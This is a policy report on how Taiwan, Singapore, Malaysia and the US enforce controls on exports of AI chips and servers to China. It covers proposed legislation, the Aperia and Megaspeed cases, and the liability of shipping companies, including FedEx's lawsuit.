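In February 2026 the ministry had already added advanced 3D printing, quantum computing and the process technology for the newest kind of transistor to its list of goods. It did not add AI processors. An earlier Taiwan News report describes what appears to be the draft of these changes, with 18 items and a 60-day public notice period.

In June, a few weeks after the Coast Guard's first arrests in the Keelung case, Bloomberg reported that officials were considering controlling sales of AI chips to all customers in China. Unnamed people cited in the report said Taiwan had agreed to follow the general direction of US policy but had not decided how far to go, and one thought it would probably use a performance threshold, as Washington does (Taipei Times, *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China*, 2026). The ministry responded on the evening of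 9 June and published an updated entity list at the same time, according to the Taiwanese technology site TechNews (2026).

On 17 June Kung Ming-hsin, the economics minister, told legislators that work on the law had begun and that the ministry would move quickly. He said several other agencies, including those responsible for national security, science and finance, had to discuss the changes before they were final, TechNews reports. In July he promised a full review of the rule that limits the controls on China to chipmaking equipment. That month the legislature's Legal Bureau recommended applying controls at an earlier stage to stop strategic goods from being exported by indirect routes, according to the Taiwanese edition of Epoch Times.

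On 12 October Kung was more definite, telling Bloomberg that the ministry would add AI servers and cutting-edge semiconductors to the controlled list, and that shipping restricted AI hardware to China would then be a criminal offence under the Foreign Trade Act. He declined to give a date, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*. The existing penalty of up to five years in prison, a fine or both would apply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*.

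Members of the ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) had proposed writing the control into the Act, and the legislature's economics committee held a public hearing on their bill on 2 November. The bill would add an Article 13-2, which would prohibit exporting specified chips, key wafer materials, components or manufacturing equipment to China without permission. It would also add a penalty article, numbered 27-3 in most reports but 23-3 in one from 聯合新聞網.

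Most of the scholars quoted from the hearing accepted the need for a control but disagreed about the method. Lin Ching-fu, a law professor at National Tsing Hua University, argued that the ministry could get the same result by using its existing powers to issue a list of high-tech goods for China. Wang Guo-chen of the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research, a Taipei think tank, wanted a law that could respond more quickly to changes in the chip supply chain. *立院公聽會討論修貿易法 防堵高階晶片輸出中國* (2026), a report by Taiwan's public broadcaster PTS, quotes both. According to 聯合新聞網, three TSMC representatives attended without speaking, and the ministry is understood to prefer using its existing powers. An official told the paper that advanced chips and computing would come first, and machine tools would reportedly follow in a later round.

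### A ministerial notice or a new article

Ministers prefer the notice partly because it's faster. If necessary, the ministry would add AI servers to the goods list and extend the restriction on China to cover them. Article 27 would then apply without a vote. The DPP has had no majority in the legislature since 2024, so it needs other parties' support to pass the bill. The ministry has said it respects the proposal, which 聯合新聞網 takes to mean that the ministry doesn't oppose it.

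But the ministry can't raise the maximum sentence by notice. The maximum under the existing Article 27 is five years, the same as for the breach of trust charged in Keelung, while the bill provides for up to ten years in prison and a fine of NT$5 million to NT$10 million. The notice would mainly make a conviction easier to get, because prosecutors would no longer have to show that someone had betrayed Nvidia or Super Micro, or that the companies had suffered harm. They would still have to show that the defendant sent controlled goods to China without a permit.

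The fine matters less than the prison term under either version. NT$3 million is less than a third of the reported price of one Keelung server, and about 0.4% of the profit that Flying Tiger allegedly made on 74 of them. Even the bill's highest fine would only equal the price of one server. Courts can also confiscate criminal proceeds, a far larger sum, if they can find the money.

The bill's more important addition would impose the same penalty on anyone who gets the goods to China indirectly, such as through transshipment or resale. Most of the Keelung servers allegedly went through Indonesia or Japan, neither of which is a restricted area. Under a notice alone, prosecutors could argue that a shipment really destined for China is an export to China, whatever destination the paperwork lists. The defence would reply that the goods went to Indonesia and that a later seller sent them on. A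 court might well agree with the prosecutors if messages showed that the exporter had arranged the whole route, but an express rule would avoid that dispute.

The bill would also authorise the ministry to list countries, companies and people who evade the controls while under Chinese control or direction, or for China's benefit. The list could include a trading company in Japan set up to hide a Chinese buyer, but the ministry would first have to identify the company.

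### What the ministry has yet to decide

The performance threshold is the most important open question. If Taiwan adopted the US formula and figures, an exporter could look up a well-known Nvidia model in a table. If Taiwan set its own figures, some chips might need a permit from one government but not the other, and companies would have to keep two sets of classifications. Liu Meng-chun, who heads a research division at the Chung-Hua Institution, expects the list to concentrate on high-end chips, about a quarter of chip types, and to restrict them by use. He argues that China already makes the older types.

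The ministry has also not announced how it will treat servers sent to Chinese-owned companies outside China. US rules cover many of these shipments, but a restriction on exports to China, read literally, would not. In its statement for the November hearing, the ministry acknowledged that companies in restricted places can rent computing power over the internet, a gap that border controls cannot close. Article 5.2 requires Taiwan to extend its controls to intangible technologies, but it doesn't mention cloud services.

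The start date is also undecided. If the ministry allows 60 days of public notice, as it apparently did for the 18 items, a draft published at the start of December 2026 could not become final before the end of January 2027.

### The arguments for and against

The first argument for the reform is that the existing charges are weak. Taipei Times notes that prosecutors have to charge smugglers under other laws, which can mean meeting a harder standard and limits the cases they can bring.

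Supporters also point to Taiwan's standing in Washington. In November 2026 BIS required licences for advanced chips sent to five countries it considered likely transit points, but Taiwan was not among them. Taiwan's server makers export machines built around American-designed chips, so similar requirements would hurt them badly. The ministry presents the reform as protection for Taiwan's place in a trusted supply chain and for its "silicon shield", the idea that the world's need for Taiwanese chips helps to keep the island safe. The trade agreement gives this argument some support because it allows, but doesn't require, Washington to reward cooperation.

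Liu Meng-chun calls the bill a declaratory policy that responds to American concern, and thinks enforcement will fall short because the industry operates across so many countries. The ministry itself says high-performance chips are small, valuable and very difficult to keep out of smuggling networks. These are good reasons to expect modest results, but not to leave the offence out of the bill. The Coast Guard found the Keelung servers although there was no law against exporting them, and the difficulty was in choosing a charge afterwards.

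Small firms have a stronger complaint because, as the ministry admits, many of them lack an internal export control programme, the set of procedures a company uses to classify its goods and check its buyers. A distributor with ten employees would have to work out whether a second-hand circuit board is above the threshold, screen customers against thousands of names and judge whether a buyer's explanation is credible. At the hearing, several lawyers asked for objective, reasonable and predictable rules so that honest companies wouldn't face unnecessary risk. The prison term shouldn't be the main worry, because under Taiwan's Criminal Code negligence is punishable only where a statute expressly provides for it. Delays, administrative fines and lost orders are more likely, and a published table of chip models would reduce them considerably.

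Beijing, which claims Taiwan as its own territory, will probably object to the planned control. After Taiwan listed Huawei and SMIC in 2025, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson accused the DPP authorities of "kneeling and ingratiating themselves with the US", and a control that covered every customer in China would be a larger step. Taiwan's leaders have also been uneasy about using chips to put pressure on other governments. In 2025 they restricted chip exports to South Africa over the location of Taiwan's representative office there, and withdrew the restriction two days later. But that measure concerned a dispute unrelated to chips, whereas the planned control would restrict goods that US law already prevents companies from sending to China without a licence.

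That reliance on American policy is also the reform's main weakness. The United States changes its rules often and with little warning. BIS issued its November 2026 rule three days before it took effect, and TSMC put some shipments to both Chinese and non-Chinese designers on hold while it checked them, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*. A company can cope with such a change by delaying deliveries. A criminal law that incorporated US rules automatically would be harder to defend, because an exporter in Taipei could face prison over a decision made in Washington that week. If Taiwan copied the figures into its own notice instead, exporters would get proper warning, but the notice would often lag behind the US rules.

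The US government also licenses some of the chip exports that it asks Taiwan to police. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved the export of nearly 879,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*. It is unclear how many of the chips the companies received. The approvals included Nvidia's H200, which TSMC makes in Taiwan. If Taiwan adopted US thresholds for its own export controls, such chips could need a Taiwanese permit as well as a US licence to go from Taiwan to China. Taiwan could grant the permit to anyone with a US licence, which would leave the decision to the US government. If it refused permits, its exporters would lose sales that the US government had allowed.

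## Singapore and Malaysia as transit countries

When US officials began to ask where AI servers were going, Singapore and Malaysia, like Taiwan, had no specific offence of sending them to China. Both governments say they do not enforce another country's unilateral export controls. Singapore has instead prosecuted buyers for lying to the companies that sold them servers, and Malaysia has announced a permit requirement for taking advanced AI chips out of the country. Both are also investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud-computing company that bought Nvidia hardware for data centres in the region. The shipments in these cases mostly predate November 2026, when BIS began to require a US licence for sending such chips to either country.

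### The Singapore fraud case

Singapore's police carried out raids on 26 February 2025, and prosecutors charged three men with fraud the next day. According to Malay Mail's *Nvidia chips for DeepSeek?* (2025), prosecutors accused Li Ming, a Chinese national, of falsely claiming in 2023 that a company called Luxuriate Your Life would be the end user of certain servers. They accused Alan Wei Zhaolun and Aaron Woon Guo Jie, both Singaporeans, of assuring a supplier in 2024 that its equipment would go only to the authorised end user. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison.

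K Shanmugam, the minister for home affairs and law, described the route a few days later. Dell and Super Micro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia. The police suspected, but did not know, that Malaysia wasn't the final destination. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference with Mr K Shanmugam* (2025) records him saying that the inquiry began with an anonymous tip-off, which did not come from any government. Newspapers linked the case to DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company. Shanmugam said only that the servers had reached Malaysia and might contain Nvidia chips.

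In April 2026 prosecutors charged Jenny Lim, the chief financial officer of the Aperia Group, where Wei was chief executive and Woon was head of sales. In July they charged three Aperia companies and Luxuriate Your Life, and added money-laundering charges against Wei, Woon and Lim. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case* gives the main allegation, which is that between November 2023 and February 2025 the three Aperia officers told Dell, Super Micro and the Taiwanese manufacturer Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user. Li allegedly told Super Micro that Luxuriate Your Life would keep the servers and lease them out.

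Prosecutors also allege that Wei spent more than S$38 million of the proceeds on a house, which the police value at about S$55 million (roughly US$43 million). The police have barred its sale and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts.

On 12 November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, over what happened next to some of the servers. Shi was a director of Superphi and chief operating officer of NJ Global Financial. Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*, which draws on Singaporean media, reports that the two companies bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. The servers came from Dell, Asus and Super Micro and were worth more than US$100 million.

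The 917 machines averaged about US$109,000 each. The 750 servers that Matthew Kelly and his partners tried to buy for Thailand in 2023 would have cost about US$227,000 each, so many of the 917 were probably cheaper than an eight-chip H100 server. Singapore's authorities say the equipment may have contained Nvidia chips, but they don't claim that all of it did.

Prosecutors say Shi's companies had reasonable grounds to believe that the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's alleged fraud. If the court accepts this, Singapore can punish the next buyer in the chain without proving where the servers ended up. Shi faces up to ten years in prison on each charge, and each company faces a fine of S$1 million or twice the proceeds, whichever is higher.

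Prosecutors have charged five people and six companies. None of the first four defendants had entered a plea by 1 July, according to The Standard's *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud*. Wei's lawyers said he and the Aperia companies would contest every charge. Shi and his two companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027.

### Why the supplier's evidence matters

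Shanmugam explained fraud as making false statements to get someone to do what they otherwise would not have done. The US controls therefore matter to the case because of their effect on the supplier. Dell and Super Micro asked who would use the servers partly because US law penalises sellers who ignore red flags, and they would presumably have refused a buyer who admitted he planned to pass the machines on. Prosecutors don't have to prove that any server reached China or that anyone broke a US rule. They also don't have to show that an employee of the supplier was disloyal, which the Keelung prosecutors needed for breach of trust.

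Prosecutors need to prove what the buyer told the supplier, and that the supplier believed it. A manager at the supplier who knew the truth would complicate the case. US prosecutors allege that two such managers were working with Company-1, the Southeast Asian buyer in the Super Micro indictment.

Wei's lawyers have asked the authorities to consider the "regulatory flux" at the time, since the deals had to comply with the rules of several countries. The US rules did change repeatedly in those years, but the charges concern who would use the servers, which didn't depend on any US threshold. The argument would be stronger if the defence could show that a cloud company and its supplier understood "end user" differently, because a company that owns servers and rents them out could reasonably call itself the end user. That reading of the term would not explain selling 917 of the servers, however.

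### Why Singapore looked so large in Nvidia's accounts

Nvidia's reported revenue from Singapore rose from $2.288 billion in financial year 2023 to $23.684 billion in financial year 2025, according to *Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x* (Shilov, 2025). Singapore was Nvidia's second-largest market after the United States, accounting for 18% of revenue for the year and 22% in one quarter. Many observers suspected that much of the hardware was going to China.

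However, Nvidia's accounts assigned revenue to the place where it sent the bill. A multinational company can buy chips through an office in Singapore, have them delivered to a server factory in Taiwan and install the finished machines in the United States, and all of that revenue would appear under Singapore. On 18 February 2025 Tan See Leng, then second minister for trade and industry, told Parliament that products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue, according to The Business Times' *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case in Singapore*. Nvidia's total revenue that year was about $130 billion, so by his figure less than $1.3 billion of the $23.7 billion billed to Singapore was for products delivered there.

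Nvidia has since changed how it classifies revenue by country. In its accounts for the 2026 financial year, it used the location of each customer's headquarters, according to The Standard's *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud*. The United States, Taiwan and China together accounted for 98% of revenue, leaving at most 2% for Singapore and all other countries combined.

The fall from 18% to under 2% doesn't mean that shipments fell, and neither figure measures diversion. When Aperia bought from Dell, Nvidia's customer was Dell or one of Dell's suppliers, so Nvidia would have booked the chips under that company's location. The 917 servers were also worth less than 0.1% of Nvidia's revenue for one year, so a country could be an important smuggling route and barely appear in the accounts.

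### What Singapore will and won't enforce

In February 2025 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, said that the country had no legal duty to enforce unilateral export measures but would follow export controls agreed internationally. Singapore Customs' *Joint Advisory* (2025), sent to traders that April, explains that Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act is aligned with the main multilateral regimes and United Nations sanctions. One such regime is the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members agree on lists of sensitive goods by consensus. Russia is a member, so the United States would struggle to add a chip threshold aimed at China. A BIS listing does not make an AI chip a strategic good in Singapore, though some powerful servers may be on the international lists for other reasons.

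The government still expects companies in Singapore to take other countries' controls into account, but in practice it punishes dishonesty. Lying to a supplier or to Singapore's customs is an offence, but shipping an unlisted server to Shenzhen is not if the trader tells the truth about it. Shanmugam told reporters that Singapore already had adequate laws and that the difficulty was enforcing them across several countries. That fairly describes the Aperia case, but existing laws don't stop truthful traders, and Singapore could do so only by adopting a control of its own.

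Singapore has good reasons to enforce only the export controls that many countries have agreed on. Shanmugam stressed that companies from the United States, China and Europe all do business there, and that the policy applies to all trading partners. If Singapore enforced American controls on chips, it would find it harder to refuse if Beijing asked it to enforce Chinese controls too. The policy lets a small trading state stay out of disputes between its largest customers.

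Singapore also has reasons to help Washington. Members of the US House of Representatives have named it as a possible route for smuggled chips, and BIS has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. Singapore's companies depend on US technology and on foreign suppliers trusting what they say. The government has therefore held joint briefings with US agencies to explain American export rules to local companies, and has offered to support US investigations into the servers in the fraud case.

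### Malaysia's permit rule

On 14 July 2025 Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) began requiring a permit for every export, transhipment or transit of high-performance AI chips of US origin. MITI's announcement, *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), describes the requirement as a way to close gaps while the government considers adding the chips to its main list of strategic goods.

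The legal text, MITI's *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025), is narrower. It relies on section 12 of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, a catch-all for goods that are not on the main list. An exporter, or anyone moving the chips through Malaysia, must give the ministry a minimum of 30 days' notice if they know, or have good reason to suspect, that the shipment is meant for a "restricted activity". The Act defines this as supporting weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems, or dealing with people who do. The authorities then decide whether the shipment may go ahead, and if so the exporter applies for a permit.

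If a company in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, wanted to send 20 H100 servers to a Chinese internet company that runs a chatbot, the announcement would require it to get a permit. Under the directive, however, it would not even have to notify the ministry unless something suggested a link to weapons. The Malaysian law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, in *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025), reaches the same conclusion from a plain reading, but adds that the ministry might insist on notice in every case. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* also leaves open how strictly the ministry will treat sales to Chinese technology companies for ordinary AI work.

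The ministry takes the broad view. MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* tells exporters to submit an assessment form whenever a product meets the technical limits, or when they can't tell whether it does. The form covers the end user, the intended use, the carrier and the final destination. In November 2026 the ministry repeated that anyone exporting such chips needs a permit. But the offence in the guideline is breach of subsection 12(1) of the Act, which contains the restricted-activity condition. A defendant who had sent servers to the chatbot company could rely on that wording, much as a Taiwanese exporter could rely on the list of 12 kinds of machine.

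The ministry copied the technical limits for chips and computers from the American ones, but the directive doesn't mention US origin, so it would also cover a chip designed elsewhere.

An application for a Malaysian permit must include a re-export licence from the country of origin, and the form's checklist includes the US licence "if applicable". An exporter who wants to send H100s to China therefore can't complete the application without American approval. The Malaysian government says it does not enforce US export controls, but it has made compliance with them a condition of its own permit.

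A person who knowingly breaks the rule faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to RM10 million (about US$2.5 million), or both. A company faces a fine of up to RM20 million. Someone who breaks the rule unknowingly can still go to prison for five years. The rule also applies in free zones, the areas near ports and airports where goods can pass through under lighter customs procedures.

It is unclear whether the rule has stopped any shipment. The ministry announced no finding of wrongdoing in its statement of 13 November 2026, and there appear to have been no prosecutions under the directive in its first 16 months. The police have an open investigation that predates the directive. It began in April 2025 under the same Act, after US allegations about proxy companies and diversion, according to Malaysiakini's *Cops probing alleged Nvidia chip diversion since April 2025, says Saifuddin*.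 Saifuddin Nasution Ismail, the home minister, declined to say whether the police had found evidence supporting the allegations.

### Chips welcome, with a permit to leave

Malaysia requires no permit or licence to import AI chips. This suits its aim of attracting data centres, because an import permit would burden every operator, while an export permit mainly affects the few who take equipment out again. The ministry said it welcomes data-centre investment but will not let the country be used to get around export controls.

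The investment at stake is large, and some of it depends on Chinese demand. A New York Times report, summarised in Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024*, describes a Malaysian data centre called A201 that is due to open in 2027 with Nvidia servers worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A Chinese technology company is expected to use the computing power. The Malaysian rule would not affect that arrangement, because the servers would stay in Malaysia.

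Megaspeed planned to build in Johor. Its subsidiary MSFusion agreed to buy about 52 acres there and still owed RM225.9 million (about US$56 million) in August 2026, according to The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit*. The seller received the balance by 9 September. A data-centre operator had meanwhile reassigned 68.4 megawatts of Malaysian capacity that it had set aside for Megaspeed.

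Malaysia also has a commercial reason to control exports. In its 2025 announcement, the ministry told companies to comply with their international obligations to avoid secondary sanctions, which are penalties a country imposes on foreign firms for dealing with its targets. Data centres need a steady supply of American chips, so an operator would lose more if the US cut off that supply than if it had to get a Malaysian export permit.

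Controlling only chips that leave the country relies on smugglers to apply for permits. An import licence would give the ministry a list of chips, buyers and locations to compare with what its inspectors found later. Without one, it must rebuild the list from customs declarations, as it is now doing with Megaspeed.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed began in 2023 as the Singapore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors. In 2025 the New York Times reported that Megaspeed had spent about $2 billion on Nvidia processors and allegedly made them available to Chinese companies or sent them to China (Shilov, *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*). Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, received more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia equipment between June 2024 and June 2025.

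The estimates have since grown. Malaysiakini cites purchases of $4.8 billion between June 2024 and February 2026. A Reuters report of 1 December 2026, carried by Head Topics as *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*, puts the contracts in Megaspeed's internal records at $13.3 billion. These totals measure different things. The records contain 110 contract approvals, including deposits, loans and data-centre agreements as well as orders, so they do not show that Megaspeed received $13.3 billion worth of hardware.

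Some of the largest entries involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese group Alibaba. They include a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440. Both come to about $3.45 million per system, more than ten times the price of the servers in the Keelung case, so the systems were probably whole racks of processors. Both entries amended an agreement to supply computing power from data centres abroad. Reuters found no evidence in the records that hardware had reached China, and the records did not identify who ultimately used the computing power.

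Megaspeed therefore faces two allegations that need different evidence: that it sent chips to China without a US licence, and that it let Chinese companies use chips in Southeast Asia over the internet. Many lawyers thought the rules at the time allowed such remote use, though BIS now disputes their reading. The published documents support the claim that Chinese money paid for the computing power, but do not prove that chips were physically smuggled.

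US officials say they became suspicious in 2024. In May 2025 they asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. If Malaysiakini's dates are right, Megaspeed kept buying for another eight months, perhaps through server makers and resellers or under earlier orders. On 23 November 2026 the US government put Megaspeed and Apex on its trade blacklist, citing concerns about possible diversion. Alibaba denies that Apex diverted any chips in breach of US restrictions.

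Singapore had begun its own investigation in February 2025 into possible false declarations about servers that passed through the country to Malaysia. On 24 June, BIS officers checked Megaspeed's premises in the presence of Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident who had led the company. Singapore's police questioned her that day and took her passport. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs gives its account in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026).

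In February 2026 the police found too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed an offence over the declarations, but concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role. They issued a stern warning, returned her passport and barred her from coming back. According to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*, she was a director only from March to November 2023, whereas Megaspeed says that she left in August 2025. A supplier who checked only the current directors could therefore have missed someone whom the ministry calls one of the company's key controllers.

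The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the inquiry began. After the US blacklisting, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore was looking only at breaches of its own law, as The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation* reports.

The case drew public attention largely because of reports linking Alice Huang to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and to Chinese intelligence. He resigned in November 2026 and returned 11 days later. Reuters could not verify her alleged links to the Chinese government, which calls the accusations a smear. Singapore never investigated her for espionage.

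Malaysia's account changed within a week. On 10 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said his ministry had not opened an investigation into Speedmatrix because it had seen no evidence that Malaysian law had been broken. Three days later the ministry said it was working with customs to find out whether any of the imported chips had left the country. It also rejected a claim Megaspeed had relied on since December 2025, that on-site checks by BIS, the ministry and Nvidia had found no illegal activity. The ministry said its visits were routine monitoring and that it had "never cleared" either company, according to CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*.

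Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says that it complies with US export controls. On 12 November it announced that it had hired a US law firm to count its processors and review its compliance. It didn't say how many processors it owned, which models they were or what BIS had examined, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. A count that matched serial numbers to purchase records would be strong evidence against the smuggling allegation, but it would not resolve questions about remote use.

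### What each government can punish

The same shipment can break the law in one country and be legal in the next.

| Conduct | Singapore | Malaysia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying to a supplier about the end user | Fraud, with up to 20 years in prison | Outside the permit rule | Can be part of a conspiracy to evade export controls |
| Lying to local customs | An offence | An offence under the Customs Act 1967 | An offence for goods leaving the United States |
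| Sending chips abroad without a local permit | An offence only for goods on Singapore's own control lists or covered by its weapons catch-all | Up to ten years in prison, but perhaps only where the exporter suspects a weapons use | Not a matter for US law |
| Sending chips to China without a US licence | Not an offence in itself | Not an offence in itself, but the exporter could not get a Malaysian permit | Up to 20 years in prison if wilful |

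If Megaspeed did send servers from Malaysia to China, the charges available to Malaysian prosecutors would depend heavily on the date. Speedmatrix's reported shipments arrived before the directive took effect on 14 July 2025. For anything that left before then, prosecutors would probably have to rely on a false customs declaration, or show that the servers were already on the main strategic list or that the exporter suspected a weapons use. In Singapore, what the companies declared matters more than where the servers went, but the police can't prove that a declaration was false without evidence of the destination.

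Each government holds part of the evidence that the others need. Singapore has the declarations, Malaysia has the import records and the data centres, and American companies know what they sold and what the buyers told them. Singapore's complaint that its police got little help from Super Micro or the US agencies is therefore serious. Its officials first told the US authorities in July 2025 that Super Micro was not cooperating.

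The US authorities may have had reasons for caution, since they were preparing or pursuing a criminal case against people from Super Micro, and US law restricts what prosecutors can disclose about evidence before a grand jury. But they also shared little about Megaspeed. They say they had been investigating it since 2024, while Singapore says it first learned of their interest on the day of the inspection in June 2025, four months after its own investigation began.

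## What shipping companies must check, and what they miss

Singapore and Malaysia are re-examining customs declarations for servers that have since been shipped elsewhere. Shipping company employees often fill in these declarations, relying on what their customers tell them. Nearly every diverted server passes through at least one shipping company, which might notice that something is wrong. Under US law, the company is supposed to act on warning signs, and BIS can fine it even if it noticed nothing.

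### What each company sees

An express carrier such as FedEx, UPS or DHL collects a parcel, flies it, clears it through customs and delivers it. A freight forwarder usually handles larger consignments and books space on other companies' aircraft and ships. A customs broker files the customs declaration for the importer or exporter. A warehouse stores the goods between journeys and may repack them. Large firms often do all four jobs, but smugglers can spread the work among several small firms.

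| Company | What it normally sees | What it normally doesn't see |
|---|---|---|
| Express carrier | Sender, recipient, declared contents and value, weight, every stop on the route | The goods, or who uses them after delivery |
| Freight forwarder | Invoice, packing list, consignee, declared value, weight, sometimes the export classification | Whether the papers match the goods, or who is behind the consignee |
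| Customs broker | Invoice, tariff code, value, importer or exporter | The goods, or any later resale |
| Warehouse | Number, size and weight of the pallets, and the goods if someone opens a box | Often the invoice, the price and the final destination |

An eight-chip server weighs about 130 kilograms, so it normally travels on a pallet as freight, but loose processors are small enough to go by parcel. Airlines and forwarders screen international air cargo for explosives, but the people checking X-ray images aren't looking for processors, and a false description won't set off an alarm.

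Weight and value are slightly more useful. A shipper who declares servers as cheap parts must also declare a low price, or the papers will look odd. The Montreal Convention, the treaty on international air transport, limits an airline's liability for lost cargo to 26 special drawing rights (about $36) per kilogram unless the shipper declares a higher value. For one server, that comes to less than $5,000, while the buyer may have paid more than $200,000. Anyone who wants to insure the full value has to disclose it to an insurer, who may then know more than the airline.

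### The duties under US law

*Criminal Complaint*, by the BIS special agent Christopher O'Neill (2025), sets out the basic filing duty for goods leaving the United States. The exporter, or a shipper or forwarder acting for it, must file accurate export information if the goods are worth $2,500 or more, or if they need a licence, whatever their value. Knowingly filing false information is a federal crime. For air cargo, the filing is normally due two hours before departure, which gives officials little time to question it.

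The US seller is usually the exporter and must find out whether it needs a licence. A foreign buyer can take over that responsibility if it says so in writing and appoints an agent in the United States. The agent, often a forwarder, then becomes the exporter under the EAR and must apply for any licence needed. A forwarder can therefore take on the seller's legal duties without knowing what is in the boxes.

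In other transactions the forwarder is still responsible for the statements it makes in the filing and must keep its records for five years. It may rely on what the customer says unless it has seen a red flag. BIS's general list of red flags includes several that a forwarder is well placed to see, such as a forwarding company named as the final destination, an abnormal route, or packaging that doesn't suit the stated destination. The forwarders that ALX Solutions allegedly named as final recipients could have seen the first of these red flags by reading their own names on the papers.

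The government has since published more specific advice. In December 2023 five US departments warned transport companies in a joint note about falsified cargo documents, among other evasion methods. BIS's May 2025 guidance dealt specifically with AI chips. Drawing on that guidance and recent cases, Morrison Foerster advises companies to watch for requests to relabel or repack goods, unusual storage arrangements, and differences between the buyer, consignee and payer. A warehouse could notice the first two, but a bank is more likely to notice the last because payment usually goes from the buyer to the seller.

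The law firm expects that US agencies will want intermediaries to recognise suspicious activity, raise it and perhaps report it. The EAR impose no general duty to report suspicious customers, whereas US banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury. Instead, BIS has said since 2023 that a company's tip about somebody else's violation can count in its favour if it later faces a penalty itself.

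The filing rules don't cover a server shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia. The ban on knowingly transporting goods in violation of the EAR does apply abroad, but BIS will find it much harder to prove what a foreign forwarder knew.

### FedEx's fines and its lawsuit

BIS reads the EAR as extending strict liability beyond the company that makes an unlicensed shipment to any company that causes, aids or abets one. It has twice applied that reading to FedEx, and *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (Judge Patricia Millett, 2022) describes both cases.

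In 2011 BIS accused FedEx of six violations for carrying goods to Syria, the United Arab Emirates and China without the required licences, and FedEx paid $370,000. In 2017 BIS alleged 53 more. FedEx had carried aircraft parts and equipment to a French company that BIS connected with Iran's military, or to a Pakistani nuclear research institute. Both had been on the Entity List for years. FedEx paid $500,000 and agreed to outside audits of its export compliance. The penalties came to about $62,000 per alleged violation in the first case and $9,400 in the second, well below the legal maximum.

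In the 2017 case, BIS alleged that FedEx's screening software flagged a recipient only if the name exactly matched the full name on the Entity List, so it missed variations even when the address was the same or almost the same. The alleged flaw did not involve hidden contents, and FedEx could have fixed it without opening parcels.

FedEx sued the Commerce Department in June 2019, a month after BIS put Huawei on the Entity List, which greatly increased the number of parcels a carrier might have to stop. FedEx said publicly that it couldn't police the contents of the packages it carried. According to Millett, it delivers about 15 million a day to more than 220 countries and territories. In court, as Steptoe's *Shipping Carrier Sent Packing as Court Rejects Challenge* explains, FedEx argued that holding it strictly liable for its customers' violations denied it due process and exceeded the powers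 Congress had given BIS. Judge John Bates dismissed the case in September 2020. FedEx appealed only on the question of BIS's powers.

The 2018 export control statute excludes the ordinary procedure for challenging an agency's decisions in court, so FedEx had to show that Commerce had plainly defied a clear command in the statute. The Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit called this kind of claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", meaning a desperate last attempt, and ruled against FedEx on 8 July 2022.

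The court relied mainly on the text of the statute. Congress required wilfulness for criminal penalties and "knowledge" for some other violations, including the one that covers transporting goods, but neither for the civil ban on aiding a violation. Commerce's regulation required knowledge in the 1950s, but the department later removed the word, and in 2018 Congress kept the rule in force without it. Congress also let Commerce decide how a violator's culpability should affect the size of a fine.

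Precedent supported the same conclusion. In 1993, in a case brought by Iran Air, the same court had accepted strict liability for "causing" an export violation, a word that appears in the same sentence as "aid" and "abet". The judges added that courts defer to the executive on national security, and that Commerce could place the risk on companies that at least have a chance to find out what the law requires.

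FedEx replied that in ordinary civil law nobody "aids and abets" a wrong without knowing about it. The court found that some states require actual knowledge, but others accept general awareness or recklessness. FedEx also complained that the rule gave it no fair warning of what it must do, but the court pointed out that FedEx had already settled two cases under the same rule. FedEx said it was disappointed and considering its options, according to Export Compliance Daily (2022).

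The appeal court ruled only that strict liability isn't a flagrant misreading of the statute, without deciding whether it is the best reading. It also didn't give carriers a standard of care or rule on the due-process claim that FedEx had dropped. A carrier with excellent screening can still be liable for a parcel that it had no way of identifying, and it has to hope for leniency. Under BIS's penalty guidelines, good-faith mistakes and simple carelessness will often lead to a warning letter or no action.

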